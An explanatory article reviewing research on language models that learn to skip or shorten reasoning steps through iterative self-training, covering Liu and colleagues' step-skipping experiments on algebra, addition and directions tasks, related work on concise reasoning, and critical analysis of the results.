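# Language models that learn to skip reasoning steps through iterative self-training

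## Step skipping and how a model is trained to do it

Large language models often do better on problems with several stages when they write out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before the final answer. Step skipping means reaching the answer with fewer written steps than the full worked solution contains, as a practised student does when solving an equation in two lines instead of four. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could learn to do this and how it would affect accuracy. They trained two small models over repeated rounds on the models' own shortened solutions. On three artificial tasks with fixed procedures, the models learned to skip steps without being told to. Their accuracy stayed close to perfect on problems of the size seen in training, and mostly held steady or improved on longer ones.

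The result matters to anyone who checks a model's reasoning by reading it. A reader can test each written line against the one before it, and in simple algebra can reconstruct a missing line without much trouble. But the reader can't tell from the text whether the model carried out the skipped step internally or jumped to the answer using a pattern that happens to work on problems like those it trained on.

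Step skipping removes part of the derivation, unlike some other ways of shortening a model's reasoning. A model can also drop filler, such as a restatement of the question, or stop once it has settled on an answer instead of checking it a third time. In both cases, a reader can still follow every step from the question to the answer.

### People who skip steps, and models with no reason to

The idea comes from psychology. In 1996 Stephen Blessing and John Anderson published "How People Learn to Skip Steps", a study of people practising an artificial version of algebra. Blessing's dissertation, *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples* (1996), describes the task, called Symbol Fun. Greek letters and other signs stand in for quantities and operators, and the aim is to get a particular symbol alone on the left of a divider, much as one isolates x in algebra. In ordinary notation,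 a problem might begin with −x + A = B, pass through −x = B − A and end at x = B + A. The last move would be wrong in real algebra, but Symbol Fun has its own rule for removing a sign. With practice, people began to leave lines out. Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, summarise a distinction that Blessing and Anderson drew from what participants said as they worked. A solver who skips overtly leaves the middle line off the page but still goes through it mentally. With more practice, the solver may start to skip covertly, omitting the mental step as well. Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, note that the sudden improvements Blessing and Anderson reported can count as evidence that people had acquired new rules.

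Someone who writes fewer steps may still think through all of them. Blessing and Dronek had 26 undergraduates solve 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half had to leave out the middle step from the start, and half only after problem 48. At four points, all the students also judged whether one line followed from another, sometimes with a line missing in between. Among the students who had begun by writing every step, a gap in performance on the pairs with a missing line widened during the experiment. Blessing and Dronek took this as a sign that these students had never skipped steps in their heads. Similarly, a language model that writes two lines where it used to write four may still be working through all four steps, and counting its lines is not enough to tell.

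People skip steps to save time and to keep their effort for harder steps, but a language model has no such motive. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, makes the model more likely to produce text like those examples. If every example shows all the steps, a correct solution with a step missing matches them less well. Liu and colleagues therefore had to add length pressure, a training signal that favours shorter reasoning. They did so through iterative self-training, in which a model produces solutions, a filter keeps the acceptable ones, and a model trains on what remains, over repeated rounds. Other methods of this kind select mainly for correct answers, but here a solution also had to be short.

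### The training loop

The loop starts from a script-generated dataset D₀ of problems with full-step solutions, which include every step of the task's fixed procedure. The training set has 5,770 problems for an algebra task modelled on Blessing and Anderson's, 2,885 for multi-digit addition, and 2,080 for directional reasoning, where the solver follows a list of turns and gives the final facing direction. Because the procedure is fixed, each problem has a definite number of full steps, n.

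To each question Liu and colleagues attach the instruction "Solve it in n steps", with the true count filled in. They then fine-tune a base model (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, or phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion) to produce the matching solution. In the simplest version nothing in this first stage is short. Its purpose is to tie the number in the instruction to the number of lines in the answer, so that a smaller number will later draw out a shorter answer. The training objective is

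$$\max_\theta \prod_{(q,\,a^{(n)})\in D} P_\theta\left(a^{(n)} \mid q, I_n\right)$$

Here q is a question, a⁽ⁿ⁾ is a worked solution to it in n steps, and Iₙ is the instruction to use n steps. D is the training set, here D₀. P is the probability that the model, with adjustable weights θ, assigns to the whole solution given the question and the instruction. Training adjusts θ to make the product of these probabilities over all the examples large. Liu and colleagues print only the product and leave the maximisation and θ implicit. The resulting model is M₀.

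M₀ then gets the same training problems with a request to use n − 1 or n − 2 steps. If the subtraction would leave no steps, the request stays at n. A filter keeps an answer if its final result is correct and it meets the reduced step count.

One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows what a successful answer looks like. The problem is to solve A·B·x·C − D/F = 0 for x, taking all the letters to be nonzero. The full solution has four steps:

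1. A·B·x·C = D/F
2. A·B·x = D/(F·C)
3. B·x = D/(F·C·A)
4. x = D/(F·C·A·B)

When asked for two steps, the model can write line 1 and go straight to line 4, dividing by C, A and B in a single step. The filter keeps this solution because its answer is correct and it has two steps.

The short solutions that pass go back into the training data alongside the full ones:

$$D_k = D_0 \cup D'_{k-1}$$

D′ₖ₋₁ is the set of short solutions that the previous model, Mₖ₋₁, wrote and the filter kept. Training on Dₖ, with the step-count instruction still attached, gives the next model, Mₖ, which writes the next batch. The main experiments ran for five rounds, which together took under six hours on eight V100 GPUs. By this formula, each batch of short solutions replaces the last, while the full-step solutions stay in throughout. The full-step solutions seem worth keeping, because phi-3-mini was less accurate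 on algebra problems of every size when Liu and colleagues trained it on short solutions alone.

Mₖ has a practical drawback, which is that somebody has to tell it how many steps to use, and for a new problem nobody may know. So for each Dₖ Liu and colleagues also train a separate model, the standard model, on the same solutions without the instruction:

$$\max_\theta \prod_{(q,\,a^{(n)})\in D_k} P_\theta\left(a^{(n)} \mid q\right)$$

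The conditional probability is the same except that it omits Iₙ. Dₖ can contain a four-step and a two-step solution to the same question, and the input no longer indicates which one to produce, so training has to divide the probability between them. At test time the model writes the most likely next piece of text at each point, so it skips steps wherever the shorter continuation is more likely, without being told to. The main test results all come from standard models, which don't generate any of the data for the next round.

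### What the filter lets through

As Liu and colleagues describe it, the filter does not check the intermediate steps. Suppose the two-step answer above had started with A·B·x = D/F, which omits the C, and had then given the correct value of x. It would go into the training data because it has two steps and the right result, even though its second line does not follow from its first. A language model can produce such an answer because it still has the whole question as input when it writes the last line, so it does not have to derive that line from the one before.

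Liu and colleagues checked intermediate steps in the algebra task with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, but they describe that check only for the original full-step data. The omission probably matters more in some tasks than in others. In algebra, a bad derivation will seldom produce the right expression for x by luck, but directional reasoning has only four possible answers, so a solution of the right length with a randomly guessed answer would pass a quarter of the time. When Liu and colleagues later tried the method on school word problems, they found frequent errors in the intermediate steps.

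### Getting started from a few successes

The loop works only if M₀ can write some correct short solutions, even though its training data, D₀, contains none. Starting with only full-step solutions is called a cold start.

The method worked on the algebra task, but the first round produced few correct short solutions. Of the 5,770 training problems, 5,308 had at least two steps, so one could be skipped. Llama 2 wrote the requested number of steps every time, but only 8.14% of its final answers, or about 432, were correct. For the 4,159 problems where two steps could be skipped, 2.77% of the answers were correct, or about 115. The first round therefore had roughly 550 short solutions to add to the 5,770 full ones. In most attempts, the model had met the step count by leaving out something the solution needed.

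But the next model is never trained on the failures. It is trained on a few hundred cases in which leaving out a step did no harm, which makes it better at producing more of them. In later rounds, over 90% of the short solutions were correct. If that rate held for the requests for one step fewer, those requests alone would yield about 4,800 correct solutions, nearly as many as D₀ contains. In the algebra task, the model came to omit certain steps regularly, although nobody had shown it which steps to drop.

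On the addition and directions tasks, Llama 2 with a cold start almost never wrote the number of steps requested when asked for fewer, so the filter for shorter answers left almost nothing to train on. One possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues do not test, is that a model can work out the number of steps in these tasks from the question, by counting digits or turns, and so could learn to ignore the instruction during the first stage. In algebra the number of steps is less obvious, so the instruction is more useful.

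For these tasks, Liu and colleagues used a warm start, adding some solutions shortened by hand-written rules to the full-step data before training M₀. The rule for addition merges two randomly chosen single-digit steps into one two-digit step. The full solution to 347 + 285 is 7 + 5 = 12, then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A merged version starts with 47 + 85 = 132, then carries the 1 to get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The rule for directions omits neighbouring turns that cancel out, such as a right followed by a left, or two about-turns. Each shortened example contains only one skip.

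The table gives Llama 2's results when Liu and colleagues first asked it for fewer steps, with the cold-start algebra figures for comparison.

| Task and start | Steps to drop | Requests | Wrote the requested number of steps | Correct final answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra, cold | 1 | 5,308 | 100% | 8.14% |
| Algebra, cold | 2 | 4,159 | 99.19% | 2.77% |
| Addition, warm | 1 | 2,844 | 100% | 98.35% |
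| Addition, warm | 2 | 2,175 | 100% | 82.58% |
| Directions, warm | 1 | 2,071 | 86.24% | 85.47% |
| Directions, warm | 2 | 2,049 | 39.19% | 29.62% |

For addition, the hand-made examples solved the starting problem almost completely. The model could also drop two steps when asked, although no example had shown this. On the directions task, it mostly failed to do so, and it wrote slightly more steps on average when asked to drop two (6.66) than when asked to drop one (6.14).

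Liu and colleagues prefer a cold start where possible because it lets the model find its own omissions, while hand-written rules may steer it towards the ones people happen to think of. They expect later rounds to weaken that influence. Their formula for Dₖ is consistent with this, because it contains no hand-shortened examples after the first model, so the rules affect later training only through the solutions that M₀ writes. Hand-written rules can make the reasoning easier to check, though, because a reader who knows that cancelling turns have been left out can put them back.

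Whether a task requires a warm start can depend on the model. The smaller phi-3-mini completed the training loop on addition from a cold start, and after five rounds it was more accurate on the hardest sums than the same model trained from a warm start.

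## Three rule-based tasks: algebra in unfamiliar symbols, addition and directions

The algebra task that Liu and colleagues used has the same form as Symbol Fun. In ordinary notation, one problem is A − B = C·x. Its full solution has two steps, C·x = A − B and then x = A/C − B/C. In the addition task, a full solution works digit by digit. In the directions task, the model writes the new direction on a separate line after each turn. For example, if it starts facing north and is told to turn right, turn around and then turn left, it writes east, west and south.

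All the training problems were small. Each task has an in-domain test of 1,000 problems of the same size and two out-of-domain tests, which use longer problems of the same kind. For example, a model trained on three-digit sums is tested on sums with up to seven digits. The longer algebra problems are also harder because they contain symbols that never appeared in training.

| Task | Training and in-domain test | Easier out-of-domain test | Hardest test |
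|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Up to 7 variables and 5 steps | 8 or 9 variables | 10 to 14 variables, at least 9 steps |
| Addition | Both numbers up to 3 digits | One number up to 3 digits, the other 4 to 7 | Both numbers 4 to 7 digits |
| Directions | Up to 10 turns | 11 to 20 turns | 21 to 30 turns |

### Results after five rounds

Liu and colleagues trained each standard model three times with different random seeds. The next table gives the means and standard deviations for models trained only on full-step solutions and for those trained on the fifth round's mixture of full and short solutions. For addition and directions, the loop began from a warm start. The table omits in-domain accuracy, which was above 99% in every row.

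| Model and task | Training data | Easier: accuracy (%) | Hardest: accuracy (%) | In-domain steps | Easier: steps | Hardest: steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, algebra | Full steps | 85.91 ± 1.65 | 7.94 ± 4.91 | 3.19 ± 0.00 | 4.79 ± 0.04 | 11.57 ± 1.37 |
| | Round 5 | 90.67 ± 1.88 | 8.10 ± 1.26 | 2.43 ± 0.13 | 4.05 ± 0.17 | 10.92 ± 0.89 |
| Llama 2, addition | Full steps | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.86 ± 0.00 | 3.25 ± 0.04 | 3.69 ± 0.06 |
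| | Round 5 | 13.97 ± 0.42 | 4.75 ± 0.87 | 1.46 ± 0.04 | 1.49 ± 0.20 | 2.06 ± 0.26 |
| Llama 2, directions | Full steps | 90.00 ± 0.53 | 42.00 ± 6.24 | 7.01 ± 0.00 | 15.77 ± 0.46 | 19.39 ± 0.29 |
| | Round 5 | 89.33 ± 1.36 | 51.80 ± 4.21 | 6.45 ± 0.06 | 14.87 ± 0.12 | 19.49 ± 0.79 |
| phi-3-mini, algebra | Full steps | 98.04 ± 1.09 | 4.05 ± 2.11 | 3.19 ± 0.01 | 6.16 ± 0.00 | 10.01 ± 0.32 |
| | Round 5 | 98.95 ± 0.23 | 11.13 ± 1.50 | 2.75 ± 0.28 | 5.60 ± 0.33 | 7.98 ± 0.44 |
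| phi-3-mini, addition | Full steps | 35.93 ± 12.29 | 5.39 ± 1.90 | 2.86 ± 0.00 | 5.03 ± 0.22 | 5.44 ± 0.17 |
| | Round 5 | 46.61 ± 12.70 | 14.98 ± 3.19 | 2.08 ± 0.12 | 2.31 ± 0.11 | 2.59 ± 0.12 |
| phi-3-mini, directions | Full steps | 91.47 ± 3.68 | 62.67 ± 18.21 | 7.01 ± 0.00 | 15.46 ± 0.25 | 24.85 ± 0.43 |
| | Round 5 | 93.73 ± 0.70 | 73.87 ± 4.17 | 6.12 ± 0.06 | 14.44 ± 0.04 | 23.77 ± 0.18 |

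On problems the same size as those in training, Llama 2 dropped about a quarter of its algebra steps and half of its addition steps with almost no loss of accuracy. Its directions answers also got shorter, but the self-training loop didn't cause this. A model trained on the full solutions plus the hand-shortened ones already averaged 6.28 steps, slightly fewer than after five rounds.

On longer problems, Llama 2 improved most clearly in addition. With full-step training it got almost every sum in the easier out-of-domain test wrong, and after five rounds it got about one in seven right. Accuracy was only 0.14% with the hand-shortened examples alone, but rose to 14.36% after one round of training with the model's own short solutions. The requests for shorter answers may explain the jump. The hand-written rule merges only two digits, but a model asked to solve a three-step sum in one step must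 add all three digits at once. At the success rate Liu and colleagues report, the first batch contained about 1,800 correct solutions that skipped two steps, to be used alongside 2,885 full solutions in training.

Llama 2 also improved on the easier out-of-domain algebra test, from 85.91% to 90.67%. The improvement was mainly on problems that need six to ten steps, just beyond the five-step limit of the training data. Llama 2 showed no clear improvement on the hardest algebra test. The difference between 7.94% and 8.10% is less than one problem in a set of 420, and the 7.94% figure has a standard deviation of almost five points. Phi-3-mini improved on that test from 4.05% to 11.13%, using two fewer steps on average.

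On the hardest directions test, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 42.00% to 51.80% overall, but in the first round it fell to 29.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. In that round it wrote an average of 14.24 steps for lists of at least 21 turns. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was adjusting from the hand-made omissions to its own. By round five its answers were as long as those of the model trained on full steps, so it became more accurate on this test without using fewer steps. Phi-3-mini made most of its gain before the loop began. It reached 71.80 ± 5.30% after the warm start alone, and five rounds added about two points, less than the spread between runs.

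### Why a shorter solution can be more accurate

To find out what had changed in the addition task, Liu and colleagues looked at individual steps of Llama 2's solutions. The training data for the full-step model contained only single-digit steps. Over the rounds, the models handled several digits in one step more often, and they got more of these larger steps right.

One example from the paper is 3909 + 641. The full-step answer adds 0 and 1, then 9 and 4, then 3 and 6 with a carry, and arrives at 1031. Each addition is correct, but the model has dropped the last digit of 3909 and solved 390 + 641 instead. It treated a four-digit number as a three-digit one, the largest size in its training data. The shortened answer starts with 9 + 1 = 10, then adds two digits from each number, 90 + 64 + 1 = 155, and finishes with 3 + 1 = 4, which gives the correct total of 4550. This takes three steps instead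 of the four needed to add one digit at a time.

This may be why merging digits helped. A model used to writing about three steps can get through a longer number if some of those steps cover two digits. Consistent with this, Llama 2 averaged 3.25 steps on the easier out-of-domain sums after full-step training. Those sums all need at least four single-digit steps, so many of its answers must have stopped early or left digits out. A low step count on a long problem is therefore weak evidence of skipping. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on full steps often gave incomplete answers to longer algebra problems. As the rounds went on, more of the short answers were correct.

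Their algebra example shows a different benefit. The problem is D/G + I + B = A + C·H·F/x. In the full-step answer, the model divides both sides by C but leaves B undivided, and the mistake carries through to the end. In the shortened answer, it divides by H only, keeps C and F together, and reaches the right expression for x. With one fewer division to carry through four terms, the model has less chance to miss a term. Liu and colleagues picked both examples to show a short solution beating a full one, so the examples show how this can happen but not how often.

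Each step that a model leaves out is one less place to make a mistake, but the remaining steps have to do more. Suppose that a solution takes ten steps, that each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The solution succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Five larger steps, each right with probability p, do better only if

$$p^5 > 0.95^{10}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.95^2 \approx 0.90$$

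A larger step can therefore fail almost twice as often as a small one before the shorter solution becomes the worse choice. If each larger step is right only 85% of the time, the shorter solution succeeds about 44% of the time.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, measured this trade-off by training GPT-2 models, an early and small type of language model, on long chains of additions and varying how many additions each written step handled. With 24 additions to do, accuracy was 68% at one addition per step, 89% in twelve steps and 96% in five. These figures imply that the average step succeeded about 98.4% of the time in the longest solutions and 99.2% in the five-step ones, so the larger steps were actually the more reliable. The reason is probably that each step also has to copy out the rest of the problem, and a model can slip in copying however little arithmetic it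 does. Across their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. Wu and colleagues describe this with

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

A is accuracy, N is the number of steps and T is the number of additions. M is the number of additions the model can manage in one step, C is the largest problem its training prepared it for, and α is a constant. The first bracket is the chance of writing down the right sub-problem, and the second is the chance of solving it. Using more steps makes each sub-problem easier, but the product of the two chances is then raised to a higher power. Under this formula, the best number of steps rises with the length of the problem and falls with the model's ability.

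Wu and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers regardless of length. The model shifted towards the five-step solutions because those were most often right. Length pressure can shorten solutions, but a model that already writes solutions of several lengths may shift towards the shorter ones without it.

A more general theory comes from Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat each step as a choice among m options, and argue that the error in one choice grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the model's input. Reaching one of K possible answers through n equal choices, with K = mⁿ, then has a total error of at most a constant times

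$$n\,m^{2/d}$$

For a fixed K, this is smallest when m = e^(d/2). Splitting the task further helps, up to a point, if each choice has more options than that, and makes things worse if it has fewer. For example, a four-digit answer could come from four choices among ten digits or two choices among a hundred pairs, and the pairs give the lower bound only if d is above about 6.6. Nadgir and colleagues count choices of single tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, while Liu and colleagues count whole lines, so this figure can't be used to work out how many digits phi-3-mini should add at once. The formula does show why the best step size may differ between models and tasks.

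### A skill or a shortcut

Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned a useful skill rather than a shortcut that works only on problems like those in training. Their main evidence is that accuracy on longer problems mostly held steady or rose. But the fifth-round models also trained on more solutions, and so received more weight updates. To check whether the extra updates alone explained the gains, the researchers trained models for longer on the original data.

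On the addition task, accuracy on both out-of-domain tests was still 0% after six passes through the full-step solutions, while the fifth-round model reached 13.5% and 5.8% with a similar number of updates. On the hardest directions test, four passes gave 34.8% and the fifth-round model scored 56.2%, again with a similar number of updates. The algebra comparison is less reliable because it lists the fifth-round model at 14.3% on the hardest test, while the main results list 8.10 ± 1.26%. That standard deviation is too small for 14.3% to be one of the three runs behind the average, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

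This control rules out extra repetition, but it leaves open whether the models gained from shorter solutions or from more varied ones. Liu and colleagues compare their method to adding more diverse answers. In algebra, a script could vary the solutions without removing any steps, for instance by dividing by the same letters in a different order. If a model trained on these alternatives improved just as much, skipping steps would not be the cause.

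Training on short solutions alone gave mixed results. In algebra, phi-3-mini reached 93.66% on the easier out-of-domain test, below both the mixture (98.95%) and full-step training (98.04%). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model without complete solutions may fall back on shortcuts. On the hardest test, short solutions alone gave 7.86%, below the mixture (11.13%) but above full-step training (4.05%). Wu and colleagues had more success training a six-layer model only on solutions of the best length for its size and the problem. It beat a nine-layer model trained on all lengths. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues kept any correct solution that was short enough, whether or not its length suited the model.

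Phi-3-mini also kept improving at algebra when Liu and colleagues ran nine rounds and let it skip up to four steps. Accuracy on the hardest test passed 18%, and the number of steps levelled off. A model improving only on small problems would probably not have done this. But the run changed both the number of rounds and how many steps the model could skip, so we can't tell which change helped.

The best result on the hardest sums is less clearly due to skipping. After five rounds, phi-3-mini reached 25.06 ± 6.79% accuracy from a cold start, compared with 14.98 ± 3.19% from a warm start. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the cold-start model's freedom to explore its own ways of skipping. But on these sums that model wrote 5.29 steps on average, hardly fewer than the 5.44 it wrote before the loop, while the warm-start model wrote 2.59. The cold-start model's accuracy rose more than fourfold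 even though its solutions barely got shorter. Perhaps seeing some merged steps in training helped it keep track of the digits even when it still worked through them one by one, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Results also varied widely between runs. In the second round from a cold start, accuracy on the easier out-of-domain sums was 38.50%, with a standard deviation of almost 29 points.

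A model can also do well on longer problems without having learned a general procedure. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al.) found that language models learning multiplication first picked up simple patterns that depend on a few input symbols, and more complicated ones later. Such a collection of patterns might work well past the training range before it failed. The gains on longer sums are evidence against a shortcut that works only up to three digits, but they don't show that the model has learned how to add.

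### Whether skipping carries over to another task

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model that learns to skip steps in two tasks will skip them in a third. They trained phi-3-mini on all three tasks together, with 2,000 examples from each. In one version, every solution had all its steps. In the others, two of the tasks also had solutions with exactly one step missing, while the third, the withheld task, had only full solutions. If skipping transfers, the model should write fewer steps on the withheld task.

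| Withheld task | Measure | In-domain | Easier out-of-domain | Hardest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | Accuracy (%) | 51.3 → 53.9 | 44.5 → 56.9 | 1.9 → 7.1 |
| | Steps | 2.65 → 2.71 | 5.58 → 5.74 | 10.68 → 10.97 |
| Addition | Accuracy (%) | 100.0 → 95.7 | 22.4 → 34.3 | 4.2 → 2.4 |
| | Steps | 2.86 → 2.59 | 4.71 → 4.75 | 5.39 → 5.35 |
| Directions | Accuracy (%) | 100.0 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 96.2 | 75.8 → 80.0 |
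| | Steps | 7.01 → 6.98 | 15.46 → 15.42 | 25.03 → 24.92 |

In each cell, the first number comes from training on full steps only and the second from training with short solutions in the other two tasks. Accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons, by as much as 12.4 points, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to skip steps can generalise across tasks. The step counts barely support that conclusion. In algebra, where accuracy improved most, the model wrote slightly more steps on all three tests. The number of steps fell noticeably only on in-domain addition, from 2.86 to 2.59, and accuracy there fell by 4.3 points.

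Some benefit did carry over, but it could be a general benefit from training on more material. Liu and colleagues list additional examples in the mixtures with short solutions, and they report no control for the amount of training in this experiment. They also give no standard deviations for it, which is a serious gap because the same model's accuracy on longer sums varied by more than ten points between seeds in the main experiment.

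Accuracy on long problems can also transfer between tasks without any step skipping. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 16 digits while also training them on a related task, such as subtraction, with up to 32 digits. The models could then add numbers longer than any they had been trained to add, which models trained on addition alone struggled to do. Training on an unrelated task of the same length, copying out the first number, gave no such benefit. Liu and colleagues' other tasks did not supply longer problems, so this result doesn't directly explain their gains, but it does show that better accuracy on a withheld task is not by itself a sign of skipping. Cai and colleagues also found that, with the same training data, the transfer appeared with some random seeds and not with others.

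## School mathematics and long-form reasoning models

Liu and colleagues also tried their training loop on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. Unlike the three rule-based tasks, word problems have no fixed procedure. On GSM8K, the loop did not produce the gains they had seen on longer rule-based problems.

They counted a GSM8K problem as in-domain if its written solution had at most four steps. This gave 6,235 problems for training and 1,094 for testing, and left 225 longer test problems. They also report results on the 1,238 longer problems in the original training set, which their split appears to exclude from training.

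| Training data | Shorter test problems: accuracy (%) | Steps | Longer test problems: accuracy (%) | Steps | Longer problems from the training set: accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full steps | 79.89 | 4.23 | 61.33 | 6.50 | 63.33 | 5.99 |
| Round 1 | 78.06 | 4.24 | 59.56 | 5.90 | 64.62 | 5.96 |
| Round 2 | 78.52 | 4.15 | 57.78 | 5.84 | 63.33 | 6.02 |
| Round 3 | 79.16 | 4.19 | 52.44 | 5.86 | 63.57 | 5.90 |
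| Round 4 | 75.69 | 4.16 | 56.44 | 5.78 | 63.97 | 5.88 |
| Round 5 | 78.43 | 4.08 | 60.44 | 5.77 | 61.55 | 5.72 |

After five rounds, the model solved 16 fewer of the shorter test problems and two fewer of the longer ones. Accuracy reached its low of 52.44% in round 3, on a test of only 225 problems. In the same round, accuracy on the larger set of long problems was slightly higher than at the start, so the dip is probably due to chance in the smaller test.

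The model also skipped very few steps. Its solutions to the shorter problems lost about 4% of their steps, whereas Llama 2 had dropped about a quarter of its steps in algebra and half in addition. Solutions to the longer test problems lost 11%, but most of that reduction came in the first round, and the reduction on the larger set was less than half as large.

Liu and colleagues found frequent errors in the intermediate steps, which the filter could not remove because it did not check those steps. They say the model struggled to answer in fewer steps because many of the questions needed the whole chain of reasoning. They connect this with work by Yu and colleagues, whose results suggest that chain of thought is hard to compress into an immediate answer. The kind of step may also matter. In algebra, a model can merge several divisions because they repeat one operation, but in a word problem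 one step may give a price and the next a number of hours, which leaves less to merge.

### Fewer words around the same arithmetic

Shortening the text of a solution is easier than reducing its steps. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to each training question, kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned the model on these solutions. They measured length in tokens and never asked for a particular number of steps. The method relies on variation in length between attempts. For example, about 8% of the correct GSM8K solutions from DeepSeekMath-7B, a mathematics model, were less than half its usual length for the question.

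The table shows averages for five small models, as percentages of each model's length and accuracy before training. MATH is a harder problem set that goes up to competition level.

| Solutions used for training | GSM8K: length | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: length | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's own, shortest of 16 | 87 | 99 | 90 | 102 |
| Model's own, sampled with and without short examples | 64 | 97 | 76 | 103 |
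| Written by GPT-4o | 68 | 98 | 87 | 91 |
| Written by people | 55 | 84 | 53 | 76 |

Plain sampling shortened solutions only slightly because very short solutions are rare, and each further cut in length requires several times as many samples. To get shorter candidates, Munkhbat and colleagues placed eight concise worked examples before each question. They combined 16 solutions sampled with these examples and 16 sampled without them, so that hard questions were more likely to have at least one correct solution, and again kept the shortest correct one. Models trained on the selected solutions wrote answers about 30% shorter on average across the two datasets.

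The examples in that version came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the self-training had some outside help, which was useful but not essential. In a version with only one prompted solution per question, GPT-4o's examples reduced GSM8K solutions to 73% of their original length, and examples from the model's own output reduced them to 78%.

Training on human-written solutions gave the shortest answers but reduced accuracy on GSM8K by about a sixth. Models trained on their own solutions, with human-written examples used only as prompts, kept 98% of their accuracy with solutions 68% as long as before, so shorter solutions alone don't explain the loss. Munkhbat and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its ability better when the training text resembles what it already writes.

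In *SKIP*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the version with short examples on two Llama models that Munkhbat and colleagues had used and on the newer, larger Qwen3-14B. The results were broadly similar. With one prompted solution per question, Qwen3-14B's GSM8K answers fell from 474 tokens to 187, and its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 93.9%. With eight solutions per question, however, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose on GSM8K but fell from 47.2% to 44.2% on MATH.

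One example from Munkhbat and colleagues shows what training removes. A robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B's solution states what has to be calculated, gives the amount of blue its own numbered step, and writes the final sum in words before using numbers. After training, the solution still has both calculations, 2/2 = 1 and 2 + 1 = 3, with a short sentence around each. Munkhbat and colleagues describe their method as cutting repetition within sentences, and contrast it with work that reduces the number of reasoning stages. They measured only tokens, however, so some of the shorter solutions may also have lost a calculation.

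### Stopping sooner in a long chain of thought

Reasoning models, trained to work at length before answering, can write thousands of tokens on one problem, including false starts and repeated checks. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, applied a similar selection rule to one of them, Qwen3.5-9B. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four solutions to each of about 3,000 problems, and Lorup fine-tuned it on the two shortest correct solutions to each problem. About 9% of the training examples were instead solutions the model wrote after reading its own four attempts. Lorup did not test how much these examples contributed.

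The resulting model, Concise-9B, used 34% fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 new problems in mathematics, science, logic, coding and general knowledge. It got 82.0% of them right, compared with 82.2% for the original. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.77 points worse to 0.36 points better.

To see which part of the reasoning had disappeared, Lorup interrupted the models every 2,048 tokens and forced them to give an answer. An answer counts as settled at the first interruption where the forced answer matches the final one and all later forced answers do too. Suppose a model writes 12,000 tokens, gives the forced answers 7, 12, 9, 9 and 9, and finishes with 9. Its answer settled at the third interruption, after 6,144 tokens, and almost half of its reasoning came later.

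Lorup made this measurement on 3,551 problems. Concise-9B averaged 3,692 tokens of reasoning after the answer settled, down from 7,506 for the original model. The average before that point fell from 5,137 tokens to 4,538, so 86% of the saved tokens came after the answer settled. The measurement is coarse because it counts any chain shorter than 3,072 tokens as having nothing to cut. On the problems where both models finished unprompted and wrote at least 4,096 tokens, the share was 93%.

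The original model often settled early on wrong answers too. The point where it settled is also hard to find in the text. Only 8 to 11% of the tokens in its reasoning came after it had explicitly stated a final answer that it did not later change.

Besides stopping early, though, Concise-9B reached some answers sooner than the original model. Lorup compared the two on a harder set of 1,276 problems, forcing the original to answer at the same lengths as Concise-9B. Concise-9B solved 930 and the original 866. Being forced to answer puts a model at a disadvantage, but even with an allowance for this, Concise-9B was 45 problems ahead. It either wrote less about each step or left steps out, but this comparison can't show which.

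Interrupting the original model once its answer looked stable, without further training, worked much less well than training it to skip steps. Stopping it when three forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy on the harder set by 9.2 percentage points, because the model, when allowed to continue, often revised an answer it had given three times.

After training, Concise-9B used fewer tokens but did worse on problems that need long reasoning. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it solved four fewer of the 1,276 harder problems than the original model. But that limit had cut off 213 of the original model's attempts and 93 of Concise-9B's. When Lorup let these continue to 80,000 tokens, the original solved another 32 problems and Concise-9B another 11, which widened the gap to 25 (95% interval 1 to 49). Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems. One possible reason for the gap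 is that Lorup capped the training solutions at about 8,000 tokens, so Concise-9B never trained on longer successful solutions.

The recipe cut token use by only 1 to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from another developer, with no clear change in accuracy. Olmo already averaged 9,800 tokens on Lorup's development problems, compared with 16,000 for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing the shortest of a model's own solutions can only help if some of them are much shorter than usual, so the one-third reduction on Qwen partly reflects the unnecessary length of its original solutions.

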